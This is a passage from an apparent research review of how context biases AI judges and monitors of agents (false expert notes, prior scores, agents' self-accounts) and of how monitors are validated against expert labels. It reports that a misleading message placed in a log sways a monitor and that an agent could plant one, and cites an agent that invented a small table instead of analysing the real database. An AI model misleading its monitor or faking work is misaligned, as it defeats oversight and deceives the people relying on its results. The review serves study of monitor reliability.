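The paper's headline figure is that a false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average when each dataset counts equally. Results for single datasets ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software bugs) to 77% (Qwen on databases, 36 of 47). Sonnet may be less resistant to false notes than its results suggest, because it produced the work it judged in two of the datasets, and models tend to favour their own work.

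The overturned share includes some verdicts that would have changed on a second run without any note. When the note's writer claimed no expertise and admitted to having only skimmed the case, judges overturned 11% of correct verdicts, averaged over judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. Even if all of the 11% was chance, the expert's note would account for about 20 of the 31 percentage points.

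On four of the five datasets, false notes led judges to fail good work more often than to pass bad work. For web research, the rates were 53% and 14%. Software bugs were the exception, at 21% and 36%. False reassurance is probably more dangerous for a monitor, since it could hide sabotage.

### Which notes have the most effect

Brown and colleagues then varied the note's wording, using only Sonnet. They gave it failed work and a fixed list of seven or nine kinds of error, and it marked the ones it found. The note named the errors on the list. The researchers measured the percentage of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet now marked as present.

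| What varied | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Claim | States that the errors are there: 65%. Says that they should be verified: 22% |
| Source | Domain expert: 80%. Reviewer: 69%. No source: 62%. Automated checker: 54%. Another AI judge: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62%. "Likely": 41%. "Appearing to": 35%. "Possibly": 22% |

A team that must pass on a suspicion could therefore reduce its influence by phrasing it as something to check instead of as a finding. But nobody had independently established which errors were present, so some of the extra marks may have been correct.

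### How the judges went wrong

The researchers sorted the overturned verdicts into three types by comparing each judge's log with and without the note.

In cases of *over-trust*, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the other requirements were met, but failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

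*Hallucination* means that the judge made up a reason. In one case, the judge acknowledged that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but then mistakenly decided that the agent had worked in the wrong directory.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stopped looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but it invented a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables and discovered the invention. With a note saying that the work was complete, it never queried them, and rated the work 95% complete instead of 25%.

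Over-trust accounted for 67–75% of the Claude judges' overturned verdicts. A panel of three models assigned these labels, so Brown and colleagues also had three people label 97 of the cases. The people's majority label was over-trust in 73% of cases, under-investigation in 18% and hallucination in 9%. The models had used the hallucination label almost three times as often, but over-trust was also their most common label.

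More checking doesn't seem to solve this. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often in runs where they investigated for longer, while the two other judges did so less often. Difficult cases probably take longer and are also easier to get wrong, so the Claude result doesn't show that investigating made those judges more suggestible.

### How close is this to the fingerprint experiments?

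Dror and Charlton's experiment on fingerprint examiners had a very similar design. Both studies compared a judge's verdict with the same judge's earlier verdict on the same evidence, after adding information that suggested the earlier one was wrong. The AI study is stronger in several ways. It had hundreds of cases per judge, whereas the examiners made 24 judgments with hints in total. Automatic checks showed which verdict was right. The AI judges also couldn't recognise old cases, because a language model starts each run with no memory of the last. But Dror and Charlton also gave examiners some old cases without a hint, which showed how often they changed their minds anyway.

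The AI judges also received a different kind of information. They read an expert's verdict on the question they had to answer, whereas the examiners heard about things like a confession, which bears on guilt but isn't an opinion about the prints. The AI judges were more like an examiner who checks a colleague's match after seeing the colleague's conclusion. They could also look for more evidence, as the digital examiners could when they searched a hard drive.

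Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the judges could not have known that the researchers had chosen every note to contradict them. Under Thompson's test, the expert's verdict is irrelevant to reading the log, but if experts are usually right, it is still evidence about the answer, as a confession is. The clearest mistakes are those where the judge's own evidence was already conclusive, as with the 200 records.

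The first table gives a rough estimate of how accurate real notes would have to be to do more good than harm. Suppose that notes are right with probability *q*, whether or not the judge would have been right alone, and that a note which agrees with the judge changes nothing. Opus would then lose about 287(1 − *q*) correct verdicts and gain about 150*q*, so it would break even when *q* is about 66%. Sonnet would break even at about 49%. Triage notes that are right 90% of the time would probably make either judge more accurate, though the true break-even points are likely to be higher because reviewers and judges tend to struggle with the same cases. A developer who doesn't know the reviewers' error rate can't tell whether their notes would make the judge more or less accurate. Even if the notes are good, a monitor that follows them is no longer an independent check.

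### Earlier scores and verdicts

A number alone can influence a judge in much the same way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Across 185,271 valid judgments, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average with this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B's ratings hardly changed.

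The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its size. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's ratings averaged 5.0 without an earlier score in the prompt and about 4.4 with one. The first digit of its rating was almost certain to be a 4 whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the score may not be the only cause.

Their other test resembles a second review of flagged cases. A classifier had sorted marketing campaign messages by whether they broke the rules, and people had then labelled them correctly. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3%, about half as many, when it saw the classifier's wrong label. On 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

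A judge's previous verdicts can also affect its next one when many items are run through one long conversation, as developers often do to save money. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes/no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals, after a history of 5 to 50 answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". Answers shifted towards the more common one in the history by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items where the model was already unsure. These results are somewhat fragile, since about 7% of the replies were unusable and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. A monitor could still be vulnerable, because almost every session it reads is harmless and a long run of "clear" verdicts might make another more likely. Temkit recommends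 a fresh conversation for each item, which removes the history.

Some systems look up similar past cases before deciding. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of those cases and their recorded outcomes separately, and found that the two pushed decisions in opposite directions. The facts worked by contrast, so a new application looked weaker beside strong past ones, while recorded approvals made approval more likely. A developer who tests only the combined effect might see no change and wrongly conclude that case histories are harmless.

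### What other agents say, and what the agent says about itself

When agents work in groups, a monitor may see their discussion as well as the final result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six AI judges rate identical answers with and without the opinions of six simulated colleagues. On questions about common misconceptions, one judge gave higher ratings when the colleagues were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four judges did the reverse, and one hardly changed. No single adjustment would work for all six judges, and averaging their ratings could hide the bias.

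An agent may also describe how carefully it did its work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether such accounts make AI judges gullible. Five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews in 19 tasks. Each restaurant either met all of a user's requirements or failed exactly one, and the judges could always see a review that revealed the failure. The assistant either didn't explain its choice, gave a short summary, gave a detailed walk-through, or gave a walk-through that also claimed it had rechecked a particular requirement. That claim was false for the bad recommendations.

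Across 4,551 judgments, the judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw. But their false positive rate, the share of good recommendations they rejected, rose from 39% with no account to 60% with either walk-through. For Qwen3-Next, the most affected model, the rate rose from 58% to 96% when the account included the claim of rechecking. Its confidence was about as high when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so a developer couldn't use confidence to filter out the mistakes.

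These rates come from runs in which the reviews left out the restaurants' names, which the judges mentioned in about 60% of their stated reasons for wrong rejections. Adding the names lowered Qwen3-Next's false positive rate from 96% to 65%. However, more detailed accounts still led to more false positives in three of the five models.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed how readily judges rejected work without changing how well they could tell good work from bad. Thompson modelled the same kind of threshold shift for fingerprint examiners. But the judges already caught nearly every error without an account, so the experiment can't show whether extra suspicion would help them find better-hidden errors.

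### Where the results conflict

An expert's claim that work was complete led judges to pass some bad work, but an agent's claim to have checked its own work made some judges more suspicious. The source may explain this difference, since an outside expert is more credible than the agent under review. It may also matter that the restaurant tasks kept the decisive evidence in plain view. Developers can't assume that a monitor that resists one kind of context will resist another. Opus 4.7, for example, lost more correct verdicts to the expert's note than any other judge, but was one of two models that barely reacted to detailed accounts.

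The evidence is also mixed on whether better models are less biased. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by swapping the order of two answers. A small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts, while the stronger MiniMax models changed 12–15%. Temkit likewise found a smaller effect in larger models from the same company. But the most accurate judge that Brown and colleagues tested was also the most deferential. Better models may be less affected by accidental features like answer order yet still defer to persuasive claims, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

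*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models directly and found that neither was significantly affected by two changes in context. The researchers gave 35 physicians and psychologists and seven models descriptions of people who might need disability support. They varied whether the bad news came first and whether an attached photograph showed a distressed face. They acknowledge that these changes may have been too subtle, and the samples too small, to reveal an effect. They also didn't show anyone an earlier verdict, so their result is compatible with the others.

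### Telling a judge to ignore the information

Brown and colleagues' simplest remedy was one line in Sonnet's prompt, which warned that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told the model to reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned from 18% to 5%. (They don't explain why this 18% is higher than Sonnet's 11% in the first table.) A page of rules based on the judge's past mistakes cut the share to 8%. Requiring specific evidence for each criterion cut it only to 16%, as did a second pass that checked whether "fail" verdicts cited a real failure.

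The one-line warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected, from 30% to 12%. In about a third of the corrections across all four judges, the note had prompted a useful check the judge had skipped, such as looking for an archived copy of a blocked web page. The warning still looks worthwhile on these numbers, because a judge has more correct verdicts than wrong ones. In 100 cases of which the judge would get 75 right, the warning would save about ten correct verdicts and prevent four or five corrections. It might work less well against other kinds of context, since the researchers wrote it knowing which bias they would test.

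Warnings had mixed results elsewhere. In the marketing-message test, a warning to disregard earlier labels removed GPT-4.1's average loss of accuracy. In a rating task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore don't recommend any of these prompts in general.

A warning may also just change which source the judge relies on. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges used a record with gaps to check whether documents were current, and missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. Warning them about the gaps restored most of these catches for three of the four judges, but also brought back false alarms that the record had prevented. The judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two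 case by case.

### Asking a copy that never saw it

A developer can blind a model to a confession by starting a fresh copy that has never seen it, whereas a person who has read the confession can't forget it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this approach with asking a model to ignore what it knows. The study used 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions. It also ran each decision with race and gender removed, to find out what the model would answer without that information.

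The table shows how far, on average, each model's answers were from its blinded answers. The unit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a difference of 1 means the odds changed by a factor of about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
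| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blinded answers. A developer could easily miss this, because the instructions reduced some average differences between groups, and the rewritten version left no significant ones. Individual decisions still changed, partly because some instructions made the models more inclined to say "yes" to everyone.

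The researchers then gave the models a tool for "self-blinding", which sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the model. The models seldom used it. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, but these rates fell to 1% and 0% when the models were told not to discriminate. The prompts they wrote for their copies were often flawed. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its prompts and Qwen in 78%. Sometimes a model left out the question, even though the copy could not see the earlier conversation.

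Blinding worked much better when the researchers did it themselves and supplied the blinded copy's answer. Both models then mostly adopted that answer. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

Using a blinded copy worked less well in 60 disputes where the biasing information was which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's answer 79% of the time (83% when the answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't). Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. Another possible explanation is that the information that biased a model's own answer also biased its decision about whether to accept the copy's. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and they gave one-word answers to short prompts, which is very different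 from investigating a long log.

A developer can avoid most of these failures by having ordinary software remove the information and by treating the blinded verdict as final. The monitor then can't fail to query its copy, leak the information or override the verdict. This should work well for triage notes and earlier scores, which are usually in separate fields that a program can drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such information out wherever the workflow allows.

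Blinding a monitor to claims in the log is harder, because the monitor needs to read the log. When Brown and colleagues moved the expert's claim from Sonnet's instructions into the log, as a message from the agent, its effect on the error-marking task was still 43%, down from 77%. An agent trying to mislead its monitor could write such a message itself.

Where the context might be useful, Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer blind and then report whether the context changes the rating. This closely resembles linear sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories. The developer would still need cases with known answers to find out whether the changes made the ratings more accurate.

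Blinding can't remove a bias that the monitor learned from experts' labels. The fresh copy has the same training as the original, so if the original learned to rate a certain agent as more suspicious, the copy will too whenever it can recognise that agent in the log. The two would then agree, so comparing them would show no bias. To measure this kind of bias, researchers could train one model on verdicts from experts who had heard irrelevant information and another on verdicts from experts who hadn't, then give both models the same blinded cases.

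## Does agreement with experts show that a monitor is accurate?

Agreement with people is the usual test of an AI judge, even though a monitor that learned its experts' biases will also agree with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, recommends this agreement as the measure of reliability. In the 13 studies it compares, AI judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%.

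Measuring a monitor's agreement with experts is popular because it doesn't require ground truth. A developer can ask experts to label a few hundred ordinary cases, run the monitor on the same cases and count the matches.

### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to misread when most cases are harmless. If experts flag 1% of sessions, a monitor that clears every session agrees with them 99% of the time.

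Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It starts with how often two judges would agree if each flagged the same share of cases as now but chose them at random. Kappa is the fraction of the distance from that level to perfect agreement that the judges actually cover. If they would agree on 80% of cases by chance and actually agree on 90%, they are halfway from 80% to 100%, so kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of judges and missing ratings, and it can treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one.

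*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI summaries of court decisions, notes that kappa becomes unstable when nearly all cases get the same label. Suppose two reviewers each flag one session out of 100. Kappa is 1 if they flag the same session but slightly below 0 if they flag different ones, even though they still agree on 98% of sessions.

### As good as another expert?

Researchers often compare the AI's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other, and conclude that the AI can do the labelling if the two are similar. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its AI judge and people, and 0.76 between people. It concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts reviewed 25 of the 626 records.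 An AI system agreed with the experts on 95.7% of labels, and the experts agreed with each other on 92.6%. The paper takes this as evidence that the system's labels are comparable in quality to the experts'.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this reasoning to monitoring. Its researchers had GPT-5-mini write accounts of an agent's actions, half of them leading up to something unethical, and showed people only the innocent-looking early steps. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.46 among people and 0.62 when GPT-5-mini's labels were included, which the researchers say confirms the labels. But they had removed people who scored very poorly against those labels, which would tend to raise the agreement. Better evidence for the labels is that the researchers had told GPT-5-mini which accounts should be unethical.

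When agreement is low, researchers may blame the task instead of the judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), kappa was only 0.40 between two people and 0.41–0.47 between the judge and people, which the paper attributes mainly to ambiguous cases. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for low agreement about whether a chatbot had maintained, softened, dropped or replaced a claim. However, even when both human annotators chose the same label, the judge matched them only 45% of the time, which ambiguity can't easily explain. The judge did much better, at 85%, when it only had to say whether the chatbot had kept the claim.

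Comparing an AI judge with the average of several experts also gives the judge an advantage. The average contains less random error than a single expert's ratings, so the judge can agree with the average more than the experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns that such a result doesn't show that the judge is better than the experts.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, uses a stricter method called the alt-test. It leaves out one human reviewer at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining reviewers about as well as the missing one did. Two models each passed for two of the five reviewers, when three were required, even though the AI judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers'. Passing the alt-test is better evidence that a model can replace a reviewer, but the reviewers may still be wrong.

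### A perfect monitor and an exact copy

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transcripts are bad. Experts catch 80 of these and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so they flag 125 in all. (These numbers are invented.)

A perfect monitor flags exactly the 100 bad transcripts. It agrees with the experts on 935 transcripts, 80 that both flag and 855 that both clear. A developer who treats the experts' labels as correct will think that the monitor missed 45 of 125 bad transcripts, or 36%, and raised 20 false alarms. A monitor that copies the experts exactly will score 100% against those labels, although it misses 20 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 45 harmless ones.

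| Judge compared with the experts | Agreement | Kappa | Bad transcripts missed | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 1.00 | 20 | 45 |
| Perfect monitor | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags only the experts' 45 false alarms | 92.0% | 0.50 | 100 | 45 |
| Second expert, same error rates, independent errors | 88.3% | 0.46 | 20 | 45 |
| Clears everything | 87.5% | 0.00 | 100 | 0 |

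The usual standard for a monitor is that it agrees with experts as well as a second expert does, which here means a kappa of 0.46. Both the perfect monitor and the monitor that misses every bad transcript meet this standard. The latter is contrived, and comparing it with the second expert would reveal the problem, because the two would agree less often than by chance. But a second expert helps only if the experts make different errors. If they all make the same errors, they agree with each other on every transcript, so only a monitor that copies them exactly, errors included, meets the standard.

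Choosing monitors by their agreement with experts can also make them worse. When a new version catches a bad transcript that the experts missed, its agreement score goes down. A developer who always keeps the version with the highest score will therefore tend to reject such improvements.

Medical regulators have a convention for tests that researchers have compared with something other than a proper reference standard. Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out separate measures of agreement for these tests. Under this convention, researchers would report that the perfect monitor has a "positive percent agreement" of 64% with the experts, not that it catches 64% of bad transcripts.

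High agreement can hide poor performance in practice, too. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI models could check a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs, each with one sentence labeled as better. Human judges did not support the label for 5.5% of the pairs. A panel of AI models matched the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the AI panel found only 11% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while the five people found 44%.

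### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a monitor's error rates, it is possible to work out how many sessions are bad from how many the monitor flags. As in the formula for positive predictive value, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of bad cases that set off an alarm and *f* the false positive rate. The monitor flags a share *q* of all cases:

*q* = *sb* + *f*(1 − *b*), so *b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

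The experts in the example flag 12.5% of transcripts, catch 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. The formula gives the share of bad transcripts as (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, which is correct. The formula corrects only the total, so a developer still won't know which transcripts the experts got wrong.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. They also explain how to include the uncertainty that comes from estimating *s* and *f*. If a monitor reads *M* transcripts, and a developer estimates its error rates on *n*₁ bad and *n*₀ harmless ones, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately

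[*q*(1 − *q*)/*M* + *b*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *b*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀] / (*s* − *f*)²

Running the monitor on more transcripts shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on how many cases have known answers. Suppose a monitor has the same error rates as the experts, and the developer tests it on 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts. Even if the monitor is then run on unlimited transcripts, the estimated base rate will be 10% plus or minus about 5 percentage points. If the developer instead checked 200 random transcripts without the monitor, the margin would be about 4 points.

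*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an AI judge saves human labels in this way. Eight models judged each other's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, making 56 pairs of a judge and the model it judged. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of these pairs, and in none of them on a second set of questions that included images.

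Many of the judges seemed accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often, because GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet 5 would have required about four times as many labels as checking answers directly. The correction depends on *s* − *f*, how much more often a judge flags bad cases than harmless ones, which can be small even when overall accuracy is high.

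These results are optimistic for the judges because Choi and colleagues assume that a developer can get the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for testing a judge with no extra effort. For a monitor, this could take a great deal of extra effort. If 1% of sessions are bad, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen sessions to find 100 bad ones.

### When the error rates don't carry over

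The correction works only if the monitor has the same error rates on new cases as it had on the test cases. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of bad cases changes, provided that the monitor's errors depend only on whether a case is bad. But the errors can also depend on which agent is being monitored, since the monitor may find one agent's mistakes much easier to spot than another's.

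Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large difference of this kind when AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *s* − *f* was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler also found a case where a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the worse model higher. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that error rates measured on one agent can't safely be applied to another. It recommends reporting a range of possible values when the test cases don't cover the new agent, though its proposed procedure still needs to be tested with real AI judges.

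Regular human audits of randomly chosen cases avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated AI judges that were biased, made highly correlated errors, or all failed together on about 8% of cases. The estimates remained valid because they relied on the random audits, and poor judges only made them less precise. But these are estimates of what human auditors would say, and auditors can be wrong. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, audits by the same experts would give a base rate of 12.5% instead of 10%.

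### When the experts' labels are wrong

Choi and colleagues extend the correction to fallible human labels. Let *s*ₕ be the share of bad cases that the experts flag and *f*ₕ their false positive rate. If the experts and the monitor err independently, then

share that both flag = *s*ₕ*sb* + *f*ₕ*f*(1 − *b*)

share that only the monitor flags = (1 − *s*ₕ)*sb* + (1 − *f*ₕ)*f*(1 − *b*)

A developer who knows the experts' error rates can solve these equations for *sb* and *f*(1 − *b*), then use the base rate to get *s* and *f*. In the example with the perfect monitor, the experts and the monitor both flag the same 8% of transcripts, and only the monitor flags another 2%. The solution is *s* = 100% and *f* = 0%, so the developer learns that the monitor was right where it disagreed with the experts.

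Independence means that the monitor is no more likely to miss a bad transcript if the experts missed it, and no more likely to flag a good transcript if the experts flagged it. A copy of the experts makes the same mistakes they do, so it violates this assumption completely. The equations then give a catch rate of 158% and a false positive rate of −4%, which are impossible and so show that something is wrong.

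A partial copy is more dangerous because the answer can look reasonable. Suppose a monitor has the same error rates as the experts, and the two overlap on 70 correctly flagged bad transcripts and 8 wrongly flagged harmless ones. If their errors were independent, we would expect overlaps of 64 and about 2. The equations now give a false positive rate of 3% and a catch rate of 96%, although the monitor actually catches only 80% of bad transcripts.

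All of this requires knowing the experts' error rates. Choi and colleagues say that when those rates are unknown, one fallible label per case generally isn't enough to determine the true rate. They say a developer would need repeated labels, a more careful review, or further assumptions.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Medical researchers often lack a perfect test for a disease, so they use latent class methods, which estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the pattern of their results. The true answer is called "latent" because nobody observes it. The World Organisation for Animal Health recommends these methods for validating tests, according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a pig disease.

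Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating judges' error rates when several people have judged the same cases and the right answers are unknown. It starts with a guess at each right answer, such as the majority vote, and uses the guesses to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

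Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without knowing the true answers, if researchers use both tests in two populations. Two tests can give four combinations of results, so each population supplies three independent frequencies. The six frequencies match the six unknowns, which are a catch rate and a false positive rate for each test and a base rate for each population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the base rates must differ, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must err independently among cases with the same true answer.

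A developer could try this method with a monitor and an expert, using sessions from two agents as the two populations. But the monitor's error rates may differ between agents, and its errors are not independent of the expert's if it learned from the expert. If the monitor copies the expert exactly, the two never disagree about either agent's sessions. Independent errors would produce some disagreement, so the method would estimate that both have an error rate of zero.

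When several judges share errors, the method can also underestimate the accuracy of a judge who doesn't share them. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests and one bacterial culture whose errors were independent of theirs. The culture almost never gave a false positive. But when the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, a model that assumed independence underestimated how often the culture was negative in healthy people. The model's 95% uncertainty range included the true value in only 8% of simulations. When the culture detected an infection that the blood tests had all missed, the model overestimated the chance that the detection was a false positive. The method could also underestimate the accuracy of a monitor that catches problems a group of similarly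 trained experts overlooks.

Keddie and colleagues raised the 8% to 97% by allowing for shared errors in the model, but they knew which tests shared errors because they had created the data. They also found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, as a developer does when grading a monitor against experts' labels. So latent class methods are worth using when judges have different training and sources of information, but they are a poor choice for comparing a monitor with the experts whose workflow it copies.

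Groups of AI judges don't solve the problem, because they share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the vote, at 70.7%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% predicted for independent errors.

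More accurate judges may share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. When *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, or 1.4 for these three models. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones gave more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three models' vote. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find shared errors before relying on a vote.

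Without trusted answers or an assumption about independence, only weak conclusions about judges' accuracy are possible. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every combination of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers. If two judges disagree on 6.5% of yes/no cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 6.5%. But if they always agree, their shared error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

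### When consensus may be the best standard

Some questions may not have a right answer apart from what experts think. Ulery and colleagues (2012) argue this about fingerprints. Researchers can know whether two prints came from the same finger, but there is no absolute criterion for whether a smudged print contains enough detail to justify a conclusion. Ulery and colleagues therefore treat other examiners' decisions as a "surrogate for ground truth" on that question.

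Using expert consensus is reasonable for some of a monitor's work. Whether an agent's log contains enough evidence to justify interrupting it, or whether an unusual shortcut breaks a vaguely worded policy, is partly a matter of judgment, unlike whether the agent copied a password file, which is a matter of fact. A developer who wants to know how experienced reviewers would read the policy has to ask them.

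Experts don't always have a consensus to copy. In the original fingerprint test, at least 90% of examiners agreed on whether to make an identification or call the result inconclusive for 73% of matching pairs. For non-matching pairs, where the choice was between exclusion and inconclusive, they reached that level of agreement on only 56%. Measured agreement can also depend on how researchers define consensus. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

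Known answers can also show that a consensus about sufficient evidence is mistaken. When 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded a distorted print, those 15 must have thought it contained enough detail for an exclusion. By the standard of consensus, they were right to reach a conclusion, even though it was false. If examiners regularly get a certain kind of print wrong, that is a good reason to say such prints don't contain enough detail for them to decide, however many examiners think they do.

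A monitor's developer could test the monitor on planted problems to measure its factual errors about what an agent did, and separately compare its judgments about how to interpret the policy with the reviewers' judgments. If the developer combined the two results into one agreement score, a monitor that corrects the reviewers' factual mistakes would look the same as one that misreads the policy.

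## How can a monitor be tested on cases whose answers are known?

Crime laboratories test their own examiners with declared and blind proficiency tests. Examiners know when they are taking a declared test. A blind test is disguised as an ordinary case and goes through the laboratory's usual workflow. Both use cases with known answers, as black-box studies do, but they assess a particular laboratory or examiner rather than a whole profession.

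### Declared tests

Accredited laboratories must give their examiners proficiency tests. They usually buy declared tests, which examiners know they are taking, from a company. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) look at the firearms tests sold by one major supplier, Collaborative Testing Services. Error rates on these tests are generally 1% or less, and courts often hear about these rates as evidence of an examiner's competence. But a competent examiner should find the tests easy, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them even easier.

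In a 2023 test, examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun, which had fired none of the four. Nearly everyone eliminated the one bullet that came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, 19% of answers were false identifications, 48% were inconclusive and 32% were correct eliminations. The testing company accepted both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct. Excluding inconclusive answers, 37% of the answers on those three bullets were wrong.

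The examiners' professional association investigated and concluded that these were real errors, not sample mix-ups. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. The bullets also varied between test kits, even though the same guns had fired them. One laboratory bought two kits and found clear enough marks in only one. The 19% and the usual scores below 1% therefore both reflect the test as well as the examiners.

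### Houston's blind tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mostly serves the city's police, began blind testing in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain how it works. A quality division, separate from the examiners, invents a case with a suspect, an address and a case number from the police records system. It prepares the evidence and submits it through the police property room. Several officers let the division make requests in their names, and the division tells them after it does so, so that they don't give the test away if an examiner calls.

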